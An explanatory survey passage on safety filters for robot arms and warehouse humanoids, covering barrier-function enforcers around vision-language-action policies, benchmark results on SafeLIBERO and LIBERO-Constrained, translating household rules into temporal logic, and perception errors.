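A robot arm reaching for a bowl on a crowded table may pass within a few centimetres of a wine bottle. "Never touch the bottle" is the same kind of safety rule as "never enter the nursery", but SafeDec's method of removing moves from a short list does not work here. The VLAs that drive arms usually output continuous velocities, so the enforcer has to adjust the command itself.

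*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety layer called AEGIS between an existing vision-language-action model (VLA) and the robot arm to keep the arm from hitting nearby objects. AEGIS does not change the VLA's weights, and it alters a command only when the command would move the gripper towards an obstacle too fast. It is a research prototype, and most of the evidence about it comes from simulation.

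### How a barrier function limits a command

AEGIS relies on a control barrier function (CBF), h, which is non-negative while the robot is safe. The simplest example is the gap between the gripper and an obstacle, for which the STL rule is "always h ≥ 0".

An enforcer that uses a CBF does not wait for h to reach zero. It limits how quickly h may fall, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

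The function α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Hu and colleagues use α(h) = 10h, so the gap may shrink at a rate of at most ten times its current size per second.

Suppose the gripper is moving straight towards a bottle and the gap is d metres. AEGIS models the gripper's speed as 0.2u metres per second, where u is the command and u = 1 is full speed. The gap then changes at a rate of −0.2u, and the condition becomes

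−0.2u ≥ −10d, or u ≤ 50d

At a gap of 1 cm, d is 0.01 and the command may not exceed 0.5. If the policy commands full speed, the enforcer cuts the approach speed from 0.2 m/s to 0.1 m/s.

| Gap | Largest permitted command | Result if the policy commands full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 2 | 0.2 m/s, no change |
| 2 cm | 1 | 0.2 m/s, no change |
| 1 cm | 0.5 | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 cm | 0.25 | 0.05 m/s |
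| 0 | 0 | the gripper stops |
| −0.5 cm | −0.25 | the gripper backs away at 0.05 m/s |

The last row applies when an error has already moved the gripper past the boundary. SafeDec's hard masking then leaves no permitted move, but the barrier condition still gives a usable command.

If the condition holds at every moment, the gap after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−10t). This is always above zero, so the gripper can keep getting closer to the bottle but never reaches it. A real enforcer acts only at intervals, every 0.05 seconds in AEGIS. The gripper can cover at most half the remaining gap in each interval, which is still safe. With α(h) = 30h, a gap of 5 mm would permit a speed of 0.15 m/s, and the gripper would hit the bottle because it would travel 7.5 mm before the next check. The choice of α therefore depends on how often the enforcer runs.

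For a general robot, the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the motion that occurs whatever the command and g(x) describes how the command acts. The rate of change of h is then

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

where the gradient ∇h(x) lists how quickly h changes with each component of the state. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, give the formal definition. A smooth function h is a CBF if, for some α, every state has a command that keeps this rate at or above −α(h). Its gradient must also not vanish where h is zero.

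A CBF requires that a suitable command exist in every state, so the robot cannot end up in a state with no safe command, as it can with a one-step check. For a heavy robot that cannot stop at once, the distance to an obstacle alone is therefore not a CBF, and its engineers would have to include the braking distance in h. AEGIS uses the distance alone because it assumes that the arm reaches each commanded speed at once, which is a reasonable approximation only for slow movements.

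The barrier condition is linear in u, so the enforcer can quickly find the permitted command closest to the policy's. It solves a quadratic program that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², the squared difference between the two commands, subject to that condition. In AEGIS this takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, under 2% of the control cycle.

In more than one dimension, the correction affects only the part of the motion that closes the gap. If the policy commands 0.8 towards a flat obstacle and 0.6 to the left, at a gap of 1 cm, the enforcer reduces the 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the 0.6 unchanged, so the gripper slides past. If the policy commands 1 straight ahead, the enforcer slows the gripper almost to a halt. It adds no sideways motion, because that would change the command more. The arm then stays in front of the obstacle until the policy commands a different motion.

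### From a camera image to a barrier

The calculation needs a gap in metres, but a VLA works from images. The enforcer also has to distinguish obstacles from objects the arm may touch, because an arm that must keep away from everything cannot pick up the bowl.

AEGIS first gives the instruction and a camera image to a vision-language model, which identifies the single object most likely to get in the way, for example "red milk carton". A second model, GroundingDINO, draws a box around that object in the image. A depth camera measures the distance at each pixel, and the software combines two camera views into a cloud of points in space. To remove stray readings, it discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.

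AEGIS then encloses the points in the smallest ellipsoid, a sphere stretched along its axes, that can hold them. Another ellipsoid, about 12 by 24 by 22 cm, encloses the gripper. To measure the gap, the software places a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and calculates the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. A positive distance means the plane separates the two. The quadratic program also turns the plane as the arm moves, so the measured gap stays close to the true one.

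Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that no part of the gripper will collide with the obstacle, provided that AEGIS has assessed the scene accurately, its point filtering is precise, and the two ellipsoids enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The proof also requires the gripper to start outside the obstacle's ellipsoid. The barrier condition then keeps the ellipsoids apart, so the gripper and the obstacle inside them cannot collide.

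The theorem covers only the gripper and one obstacle, not the rest of the arm or other objects on the table. Its assumptions may also fail because the pipeline discards a fifth of the points before fitting an ellipsoid to the obstacle, so the ellipsoid may not enclose all of it.

### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built the SafeLIBERO benchmark by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard set for testing VLAs. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and another with it in the arm's path. The resulting 32 scenarios have 50 episodes each, for a total of 1,600. The underlying policy was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

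When the arm could move its gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9%. With full motion, the share rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Each cell below gives the percentage of collision-free episodes with full motion, followed by the percentage in which the robot completed the task.

| Tasks | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial (varied layout) | 14.0 / 59.3 | 68.0 / 68.5 |
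| Goal (varied instruction) | 20.0 / 60.0 | 76.5 / 82.8 |
| Object (varied target) | 18.0 / 57.5 | 71.3 / 72.5 |
| Long (several steps) | 16.5 / 54.3 | 59.8 / 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 / 57.8 | 68.9 / 67.5 |

Task success mostly rose, but on the long tasks it fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The rise came because an arm that knocks over a carton often blocks its own way to the target.

A collision does not end an episode, so a robot can knock over the bottle and still score a success. Two later studies re-ran AEGIS and measured how often the robot completed the task without hitting anything. Wilkinson and colleagues found that it did so in 54.4% of episodes with AEGIS, compared with 18.3% without a filter. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) reports 49.8%, compared with 15.1%. AEGIS roughly triples safe completion, but only to about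 half of all episodes.

Hu and colleagues also tested AEGIS on a real arm, in two tasks with two obstacle arrangements each. The unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them, but the team published these results as video rather than counts.

### Why collisions remain

With full motion, about three episodes in ten still contain a collision. The theorem's assumptions fail in those episodes, so they do not contradict it. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions to obstacles that the vision-language model misidentified, errors in locating obstacles, point filtering that underestimated their size, and arm links that the barrier does not cover.

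The failures are also concentrated in certain scenes. English and colleagues report that, in the translation-only setting, AEGIS avoided collisions in all 50 episodes of four scenarios but in only 32% of another. Chance alone would not produce such a spread around an average of 78%, but a mistake that recurs whenever the same objects appear would. Agarwal and Raghunathan recorded such a mistake in a related filter, which guarded the wrong object in six of 624 episodes because of the same plausible but wrong phrase.

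Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests also indicate how much each cause contributes. The table gives the percentage of SafeLIBERO episodes with a collision when the filter protected different parts of the arm, using either camera-based estimates or exact simulator data.

| Protected parts | Estimated obstacle | Exact obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper only | 31.3 | 21.9 |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2 | 14.4 |

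Perfect knowledge of the obstacle lowers the collision rate by 9 to 11 percentage points, and protecting more of the arm lowers it by 6 to 8. With both, one episode in seven still counts as a collision. The elbow, the upper arm and anything in the gripper remain unprotected. When Wilkinson and colleagues removed the protection for held objects from their own filter, the share of collision-free episodes fell from 91.2% to 76.7%.

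The benchmark also defines collisions strictly, counting any episode in which the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, even if the robot never touched it. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with moving obstacles, the simulator recorded contact between robot and obstacle in 82% of the unfiltered policy's collision episodes, but in only 48% of the filtered policy's. The remaining collisions also tend to be milder. In collisions on the static benchmark, the obstacle moved a median of 147.7 mm without a filter and 32.5 mm with the wrist and forearm protected.

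### Corrections that take the policy into unfamiliar positions

A safety filter can prevent a collision but still cause the task to fail. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper higher than it had been in almost any training example. The policy then behaved erratically and did not return to the target. This is an example of distribution shift, in which a policy has to act in situations that differ from those it learned from. Here the filter causes the shift, and it has more chances to do so during long tasks, which may explain their lower success rate.

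Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a real arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They trained π0.5 on 200 demonstrations of each of two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 20 attempts at each task, but still completed the sponge task in 30% of attempts and the drawer task in 45%. With a filter built like AEGIS, it never hit the obstacle but completed only 5% of attempts at each task. The filter reduced success less overall for a second VLA, GR00T N1.5, whose success rate rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task and fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task.

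The remedy was to vary the demonstrations while keeping their number at 200. In one version, human operators completed the task along curved or sideways-shifted paths, with no obstacle in the way. In the other, they steered over or around an obstacle. Both versions gave π0.5 practice in acting from the positions into which the filter pushed it. With the filter on, it then completed the two tasks 65% and 75% of the time after training on the first version, and 75% and 90% of the time after training on the second.

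The policies still needed the filter after this training. When Huang and colleagues switched it off in the sponge task, the retrained policies avoided familiar obstacles in 65% to 80% of attempts and unfamiliar ones in 35% to 50%. With the filter on, they avoided both kinds in every attempt. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but across both tasks and both VLAs, none of the 240 filtered attempts with familiar obstacles ended in a collision. The barrier therefore seems to work reliably when a single prominent object is in the way and the cameras locate it well.

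*DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) similarly argues that a filter can only deflect a policy towards movements the policy has already learned. The policy is therefore trained on randomly generated detours. At run time, software samples 32 detours and picks the one with the lowest collision cost. On SafeLIBERO, this policy completed 52.2% of episodes without a collision, compared with 26.6% for AEGIS, which often avoided the obstacle but ran out of time. The tests of both methods left out some of the tasks and used a small policy that received object positions directly from the simulator, so neither figure is comparable with those for π0.5.

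### Correcting the planned movement instead of the next command

English and colleagues attribute much of the disruption to AEGIS checking only the next command, so that it steps in late, when only a large correction will work. Their alternative uses flow matching, the method by which π0.5 produces its commands. The model starts from random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a sequence of ten future commands.

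After each round of refinement, the software predicts where the ten commands would take the gripper and calculates the gap to the obstacle at each position, minus a safety margin of 1 cm. Each gap must be at least a tenth of the one before it, which is the barrier condition in step-by-step form. If any gap is too small, the software finds the smallest change to the whole sequence that satisfies the condition. The next round starts from the corrected sequence, so the model can adjust the remaining commands to fit the detour.

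On SafeLIBERO, the method avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes and completed the task in 81.62%. English and colleagues compare these figures with AEGIS's translation-only results of 77.9% and 68.1%, but two differences in the test conditions favour the newer method. It took the obstacle's position from the simulator, whereas AEGIS had to estimate it from images. Its robot also seems to have had more time, since AEGIS's episodes on the three shorter groups of tasks ended after 300 steps, while episodes in one of the newer method's scenarios lasted 484 steps on average.

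In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, exact obstacle data alone cut the collision rate of a gripper-only filter by 9 percentage points, so it could account for the whole 5-point gain in avoidance. Task success improved more, especially on the long tasks, where it rose from 43.75% to 76.75%. This fits the idea that earlier and smaller corrections disturb the policy less, though extra time may have contributed. A fair test would give both methods the same obstacle data and time limit.

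### Keeping up with moving obstacles

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start of an episode, because its vision-language model is too slow to run at every step. If someone then moves the obstacle, the barrier stays in its original position.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids the slow model by reading the target from the VLA itself. A VLA contains many attention heads, which weight parts of the image as the model computes its output. Park and colleagues found one head in the VLA π0.5 that reliably gives the most weight to the object the arm is about to reach for. Their filter treats that object as the target and every other object as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets the most weight, the filter treats all of them as obstacles. An object tracker updates their positions 20 times a second.

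In scenes added to SafeLIBERO, an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the task. Averaged over the four groups of tasks in these scenes, a filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start had collisions in 70.8% of episodes, compared with 26.9% for the attention-guided filter. In the original static scenes, the attention-guided filter had collisions in 27.4% of episodes, compared with 20.8% for the fixed-position filter. The fixed-position filter had exact information from the simulator about which object was the obstacle, an advantage AEGIS itself does not have.

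The design makes the filter partly dependent on the policy it is meant to check. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, the filter will probably classify that object as the target and stop keeping the arm away from it. Park and colleagues also found that the head gave less weight to the correct object in episodes that later failed, so the filter has the worst information when the policy is performing badly. They describe their barrier as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate.

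Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter finds the obstacle the same way AEGIS does, then follows it with optical flow, which tracks small patches of the image from frame to frame. Every quarter of a second, the software moves the obstacle's ellipsoid to the new position. This assumes that the object stays at the same height and doesn't turn much. In a test where the obstacle moved 30 cm, tracking reduced collisions from 30.3% to 22.4%.

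To guarantee safety around a moving obstacle, the barrier condition should include the obstacle's speed as well as its position. If the bottle in the earlier example moves towards the gripper at 0.05 m/s, the gap changes at −0.2u − 0.05, and the limit becomes u ≤ 50d − 0.25. At 1 cm, the largest permitted command is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter has no such term, so they present its performance with moving obstacles as an experimental result rather than a proof. Wilkinson and colleagues include the term but note that an obstacle can still approach faster than the arm can retreat.

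In that case no permitted command exists, and the filter needs a fallback. Park and colleagues stop the arm, which may leave it in the path of the approaching object. Agarwal and Raghunathan's prototype carries out the policy's original command, so the arm is unprotected when the situation is most difficult. They name a safe fallback as future work.

### Protecting the rest of the arm

If only the gripper has a barrier, the forearm can still sweep a glass off the table. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter places five ellipsoids over the gripper, wrist and forearm, each with its own barrier condition. The VLA commands only the gripper's motion, so the software has to predict how each link will move in response. When obstacles were moved by hand near a small real arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes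 with the filter and 13 without it.

Wilkinson and colleagues aim to protect the whole arm from collisions. Their software marks the occupied parts of the workspace and solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive everywhere else, so one smooth function serves as the barrier for the entire scene. The filter applies the condition to several hundred points on the arm and any object it holds, and it enlarges the obstacles slightly to account for the gaps between points.

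The next table compares each of these filters with AEGIS, except Park's, which it compares with the filter with a fixed obstacle position. Each cell gives the percentages of episodes without a collision, with the task completed, and with both. The tests used different collision criteria and obstacle data, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | No filter | AEGIS or fixed filter | Newer filter |
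|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, static obstacles | 16.6 / 60.0 / 15.1 | 69.3 / 64.9 / 49.8 | 73.0 / 60.3 / 51.7 |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, six motion conditions | 34.4 / 62.9 / 29.4 | 64.3 / 62.6 / 44.9 | 72.7 / 61.4 / 50.4 |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 23.8 / 69.4 / 21.4 | 29.3 / 63.5 / 25.5 | 73.1 / 69.1 / 55.8 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, static obstacles | 23.1 / 49.1 / 18.3 | 73.0 / 68.1 / 54.4 | 91.2 / 55.5 / 52.1 |

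The whole-arm filter of Wilkinson and colleagues had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but it did not complete more tasks safely. It often kept the arm away from an object that the policy was still directing it to grasp. Fewer collisions may be worth the failed tasks for a robot working near people or glassware, since a collision usually does more harm than a failed task.

Grasping also creates a gap in the proof. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) adds the held object to the protected shape as soon as the gripper closes on it. The enlarged shape may already be too close to a neighbouring object, even if the arm was at a safe distance a moment earlier. The guarantee therefore holds before the grasp, but holds afterwards only if the enlarged shape starts out clear. With the filter, 97.38% of episodes were free of collisions with any object outside the task, a broader criterion than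 the original benchmark's, and 59.38% were completed safely.

Safe completion thus stays between 50% and 60% for all these newer filters, even where collisions are rare. The benchmark may be part of the reason. O'Mahoney and colleagues left out about 20% of it because every grasp or placement in the training demonstrations would have hit the obstacle. A policy that only reproduces those movements cannot complete such a task safely, whichever filter is used.

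## Rules stated in everyday language or about what a camera sees

In the cases described so far, engineers wrote the rules as formulas about positions and distances. An owner is more likely to say "do not carry hot liquid past a child". Before a robot can apply that rule, someone has to turn it into a formula, and software has to recognize hot liquids and children in sensor data.

### A household rule as a formula

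"Past" has no exact meaning, so the author has to choose one. One reading is that the robot must stay more than 1.0 m from any child while it holds a hot liquid:

always ((holding and liquid and hot) implies distance to child > 1.0 m)

The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of A's robustness and B's. "Not" reverses the sign, and the robustness of "A implies B" is the larger of B's robustness and the negative of A's. As an invented example, suppose that "hot" means above 50 °C, and that "holding" and "liquid", which are either true or false, count as 100 when true and −100 when false.

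| Situation | Robustness | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Holding tea at 65 °C, child at 1.5 m | 0.5 | kept |
| Holding tea at 65 °C, child at 0.8 m | −0.2 | broken |
| Holding tea at 49.9 °C, child at 0.8 m | 0.1 | kept |
| Letting go of tea at 65 °C, child at 0.8 m | 100 | kept |

Mixing units is a problem here too, since the third value is in degrees. The fourth value is a worse problem, because a robot that drops the tea beside the child is no longer holding anything and so gets the best value in the table.

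### Translating an instruction and planning with it

Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, describe a research system in which a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, writes the formula. The model receives the instruction, a camera image and a fixed list of terms that the software can already evaluate, such as "grasped" and "placed", and it may combine only these terms. The software can therefore check every formula the model produces, but the model cannot express a rule about heat until an engineer adds a term for heat.

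One part of the formula lists rules that must hold throughout the task, such as keeping away from an obstacle. The other lists goals with time windows, such as opening a drawer, picking up an object and placing it inside. Software splits the task into one stage per goal and attaches all the permanent rules to every stage, so they still apply when the robot starts its next goal.

For each stage, a search algorithm finds a collision-free path for the arm. A controller then follows the path, looking 16 steps (1.6 seconds) ahead. It chooses the movements with the lowest total of

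distance from the path + effort − λ · robustness

carries out the first step, and repeats the calculation a tenth of a second later. The engineer sets λ, the weight of the rule. Because robustness is only one term in the total, the controller may accept a violation if avoiding it would cost too much elsewhere. A barrier condition like the one in AEGIS doesn't allow that trade. The controller also assumes that everything it sees will stay where it is for those 1.6 seconds, in which a child walking at 1 m/s covers 1.6 m.

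A monitor computes the robustness as the robot moves. If a safety rule's robustness falls too low or a deadline passes, the vision-language model receives the name of the rule, the time and the margin, and makes a new plan. In one test, a ketchup bottle blocked a drawer that the robot had to close. In 11 of 20 trials with a record of recent images and robustness values, the system determined that it had to remove the bottle. Without the record, it did so in 4 of 20.

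STeP replaces the learned policy with a planner, so it is not an enforcer in the sense used so far. It does show how much a robot can do with automatic translation.

### How often STeP kept the rules

Torshizi and colleagues built LIBERO-Constrained, a benchmark of 49 tasks, by adding rules to simulated LIBERO tasks. Spatial rules include forbidden regions, logical rules include a required order, and temporal rules include waiting times and deadlines. The researchers compared STeP with SmolVLA (a small VLA) and with a version of STeP in which the vision-language model writes a cost function directly instead of an STL formula. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the task, the percentage in which it broke a rule, and the percentage in which it completed the task without breaking one ("safe success").

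| Rules (tasks) | SmolVLA | STeP without STL | STeP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (23) | 48 / 48 / 22 | 26 / 57 / 17 | 87 / 26 / 74 |
| Logical (8) | 25 / 50 / 25 | 67 / 22 / 67 | 100 / 0 / 100 |
| Temporal (11) | 36 / 91 / 0 | 8 / 83 / 0 | 82 / 27 / 73 |
| Combined (7) | 0 / 14 / 0 | 14 / 43 / 0 | 86 / 14 / 86 |
| All (49) | 35 / 53 / 14 | 27 / 55 / 20 | 88 / 20 / 80 |

STeP's safe success is far higher than either alternative's, but it still broke a rule in one run in five. On the combined tasks, SmolVLA broke rules no more often than STeP, but it completed no tasks. The version without STL is a fairer comparison than SmolVLA, which worked from images while STeP took object positions from the simulator. That version also completed far fewer tasks than STeP, which suggests that the formula helped to organise the work as well.

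The team again compared STeP with the version without STL, this time on a real UR3e arm in tasks involving forbidden regions, sorting, a shared workspace and fragile objects. Here a vision model labelled the objects and a depth camera located them. STeP had a higher safe success rate in all four categories, and the largest gain, 45 percentage points, was on fragile objects.

### Terms defined by example images

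STeP needs a measurement for every term. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to define a term with pictures instead.

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) relies on a vision encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to get embeddings that are close together. To define "object not grasped", an engineer supplies example images of an open gripper beside the object. The term is true when the current image's embedding is within a distance ε of any example's embedding. The engineer can then use the term in formulas with "always", "eventually" and "until".

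In the paper's example, ε is 0.409 and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin, ε minus the distance, falls from 0.082 to about −0.02, so the rule "always (object not grasped)" fails at the fourth frame, when the gripper closes on the object.

The threshold determines what the term means, and the paper gives two ways to set it from recorded runs in which the correct answer for every frame is known. One picks the ε with the best F1 score, which balances precision (how many of the frames the monitor marks are right) against recall (how many of the true frames it finds). The other, from a statistical method called conformal prediction, limits the chance of missing a true frame:

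1. In each of n recorded runs, find the frames in which the term is really true and note the largest distance among them. A smaller threshold would miss that frame.
2. Sort these n distances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and set ε to the k-th smallest distance, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 40 runs and α = 0.1, k is 37. If a new run comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its largest distance is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 41st, so it ranks in the first 37 with probability at least 37/41, or about 90%. When it does, the monitor finds every true frame in that run.

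This guarantee is narrow because it permits a missed frame in one run in ten and does not limit false alarms. An engineer who wants α = 0.01 needs at least 99 recorded runs, since otherwise k exceeds n. The new run must also resemble the recorded ones, and a run in a different kitchen or with a child in a costume may not.

The engineer also has to choose a term that describes the danger. A generous threshold for "cup tilted" catches more spills because the monitor counts more images as tilted. If the term is "cup upright" and the rule is "always upright", the same procedure makes the monitor accept more images as upright and miss more spills.

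### What the ETL experiments found

The researchers tested ETL on a simulated car and on simulated and real robot arms. The table gives precision and recall, in percent, for single terms in simulation.

| Term | Best-F1 threshold | Conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Car has reached its goal | 87 / 83 | 79 / 93 |
| Car is close to the obstacle | 69 / 94 | 70 / 92 |
| Arm has grasped the object | 97.1 / 99.9 | 97.6 / 88.3 |
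| Arm has placed the object | 90.1 / 100 | 92.6 / 91.6 |

The conformal threshold raised recall only for the car's goal, although Kapoor and colleagues present it as the cautious choice. For the other three terms, including the one about the obstacle, the best-F1 threshold was more permissive. The conformal threshold's advantage is its proven error rate.

On five recordings of real robot arms from the DROID data set, ETL had a mean F1 score of 0.813 and identified the correct order of events in four. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, scored 0.390 and got the order right in two. ETL did badly when two situations looked alike. In a separate test on DROID recordings, it found every frame in which the robot had released an object, but only 16% of the frames it marked were correct, because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. An ordinary camera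 would have the same difficulty telling hot tea from cold.

ETL raises an alarm when the images it has already received break the rule, but another component has to determine what the robot does next.

### Terms that give no warning

Many everyday terms are either true or false, which makes them hard to use in control. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* gives the example of "light on", whose robustness is −1 whenever the light stays off, whether the robot nearly touched the switch or moved away from it. A recogniser that answers only "child" or "no child" has the same problem, because its answer doesn't change as the robot approaches a doorway with a child playing behind it.

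For goals, the method avoids this defect by ranking the policy's proposed moves by their predicted outcomes. It ranks them with an automaton, a diagram of states that records which parts of the rule remain to be done. With this method, a simulated arm carried out six composite instructions in 94.3% of attempts on average.

In three simulated tasks, the optional controller for safety rules raised the share of runs that both completed the task and followed the rule from 14% to 92.7%. However, the controller requires a margin, so it would still need a measured distance to keep tea away from a child. The ranking also considers only the next change in the terms.

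### Errors in translation

A formula translated from plain English can look right and still be wrong. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six language models 15 plain-English requirements and asked for five translations of each. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. Four of the six models failed in all five attempts. The typical formula permitted the override when neither condition held, but did not forbid it when one did. An owner who says "you may carry drinks, except hot ones near a child" could likewise get a formula that permits cold drinks but does not forbid carrying hot ones near a child.

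*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports similar trouble with "unless", which a language model treated as a plain "not" in an aerospace requirement where it meant "until this happens". STeP seems to have the same weakness. In five of six tests with altered tasks, it succeeded in 54% to 89% of runs. In the sixth, where the changes affected the goal itself, it succeeded in only 16%. Torshizi and colleagues think this is probably because rewording can easily turn one goal term into another, such as "open" into "turn on".

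### Errors in recognition

If the robot fails to detect the child, the tea rule counts as satisfied, even if its formula is correct. The rule restrains the robot only when all three recognisers are right. If each recogniser detects 95% of true cases and their errors are independent, all three succeed 86% of the time.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, measured how well eleven vision-language models recognise a violation. Each model received 500 images of a simulated arm, along with a rule to avoid certain objects, and had to classify whether anything had disturbed those objects. Half the images showed a violation. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the violations, and GPT-5.5 detected 52.8%. Four models detected fewer than 2% because they labelled almost every image safe. RoboBrain2.0-32B detected 85.6%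 but also wrongly flagged 64.4% of the safe images.

The same researchers trained a safety filter that takes the rule as text rather than as a formula. In a wiping task, the arm hit a forbidden object in 84% of runs without the filter, 72% when the filter used camera images, and 48% when it used the objects' true positions. In a pick-and-place task, the filter reduced the rate from 76% to 46% with either input, so perception explains only part of the failures. AEGIS, which also relies on a vision-language model, sometimes misidentified the obstacle.

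Replacing "hot" with "not known to be cold" can make the rule less dependent on recognition. The robot would then keep any cup away from children unless a sensor showed that it was cool. It would take needless detours with some cold drinks, but that is better than carrying a hot drink near a child.

### Cases the author forgot

The tea rule covers only carrying. It allows the robot to drop the cup, as the robustness values showed, or to put it down at the edge of a table within the child's reach. It also doesn't cover hot oil on a spoon, or a child who runs up while the robot is standing still. Each case needs another clause, such as "never open the gripper unless the cup is resting on a surface".

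A language model can help find missing rules. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the names of the object in the gripper and the objects nearby, and asked which combinations were unsafe. For a cup of water and a laptop, it returned three rules: the cup must not go above the laptop, the arm should be cautious near the laptop, and the cup must stay upright. Software then extended the laptop's measured shape upwards and used a CBF to keep the gripper out of that space. To make the arm more cautious, the software tightened the limit on how fast the gripper could approach the boundary.

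The researchers compared the model's rules with a list of more than 50 they wrote themselves. When they asked about one combination at a time, the model found 99% of the listed rules, but 40% of the rules it produced were not on the list. When they asked for everything at once, it found 78%, and 71% of its rules were not on the list. They had adjusted the prompt until the results were good enough, so performance on new scenes could be worse.

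With the filter on, a real arm under human control broke none of the generated rules in 40 runs. With a filter that checked only for collisions, the arm was breaking rules up to 65% of the time, depending on the scene and the object. Nothing in the scenes moved unless the robot moved it, and the test couldn't detect a rule that the model had failed to generate.

### Whether a written rule is easier to correct

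These failures support a serious objection to formal rules in the home. The danger now comes from errors in the rule's wording or the robot's perception, because the proof assumes both are correct.

Defenders of formal rules reply that people can inspect, test and correct a written rule, but can't read or edit a habit stored in a policy's weights. The evidence is weakest for inspection. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether given STL formulas would always lead a team of simulated robots to win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose the correct one of three possible answers 45% of the time. They did better than that on formulas that guaranteed a win, but were wrong more often than right on formulas that allowed the team to lose. They were about equally confident either way. Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

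Testing is more promising, because people can judge what a robot does without reading a formula. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) start with ten example runs that the user has marked as acceptable or not. Their software lists the formulas that fit these answers, finds a run that one formula allows and another forbids, and asks the user about it. Each answer eliminates at least one formula. For a delivery robot, the software might show two pickups followed by a single delivery. A user who rejects this run rules out "every pickup is followed by a delivery at some point" in favour of a stricter rule that also forbids a second pickup before the delivery.

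The software found all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate, and it needed fewer than seven further questions on average. A program stood in for the user and always answered correctly, so real owners would probably have to answer more questions. The software also can't ask about anything outside its list of terms. It could show the owner a run in which the robot drops the tea, but it could learn the missing clause only if the list included a term for "resting on a surface".

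The clearest advantage of a written rule is that it is easy to correct. Changing 1.0 m to 1.5 m takes one edit, and the enforcer uses the new number at its next check. *Logic-VLA* instead gives the formula to a trained policy as an input. In simulated drone flights, the policy satisfied 82.0% of formulas from its training and 74.8% of formulas with familiar structures but new numbers.

The reply is less convincing for the terms than for the formula, because a term like "child" still depends on a trained network. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret terms based on embeddings. But the network that recognises children does only that, so an engineer can test it on labelled images, measure how many children it misses, and replace it without changing the rest of the robot. An engineer cannot do this with a policy that has learned to be careful around children, because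 it has no separate part to test.

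## Keeping distance from people in warehouses

The tea rule requires software that can recognise hot liquids and children. The main rule for a warehouse robot is simpler because the robot only has to detect people and measure how far away they are. Many industrial robots already follow such a rule, and some are certified for it. The rule is much harder to apply to a robot that has to balance.

### What Agility says Digit 5 will do

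On 15 September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a two-legged robot for factories and warehouses. According to the technology site techAU, it stands 1.81 m tall, weighs 129 kg and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg. The company describes the robot's safety design in its press release, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The robot uses AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor to watch for people at all times. When someone comes too close, an independent safety controller triggers and oversees its response, which is to move out of the way, stop or sit down. The robot also uses sounds and visual signals, such as lights, to show people nearby what it is about to do.

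This design is an enforcer with a distance rule and more than one fallback. The separate controller matters because, as Schneider argued, the software being watched must not be able to alter the enforcer.

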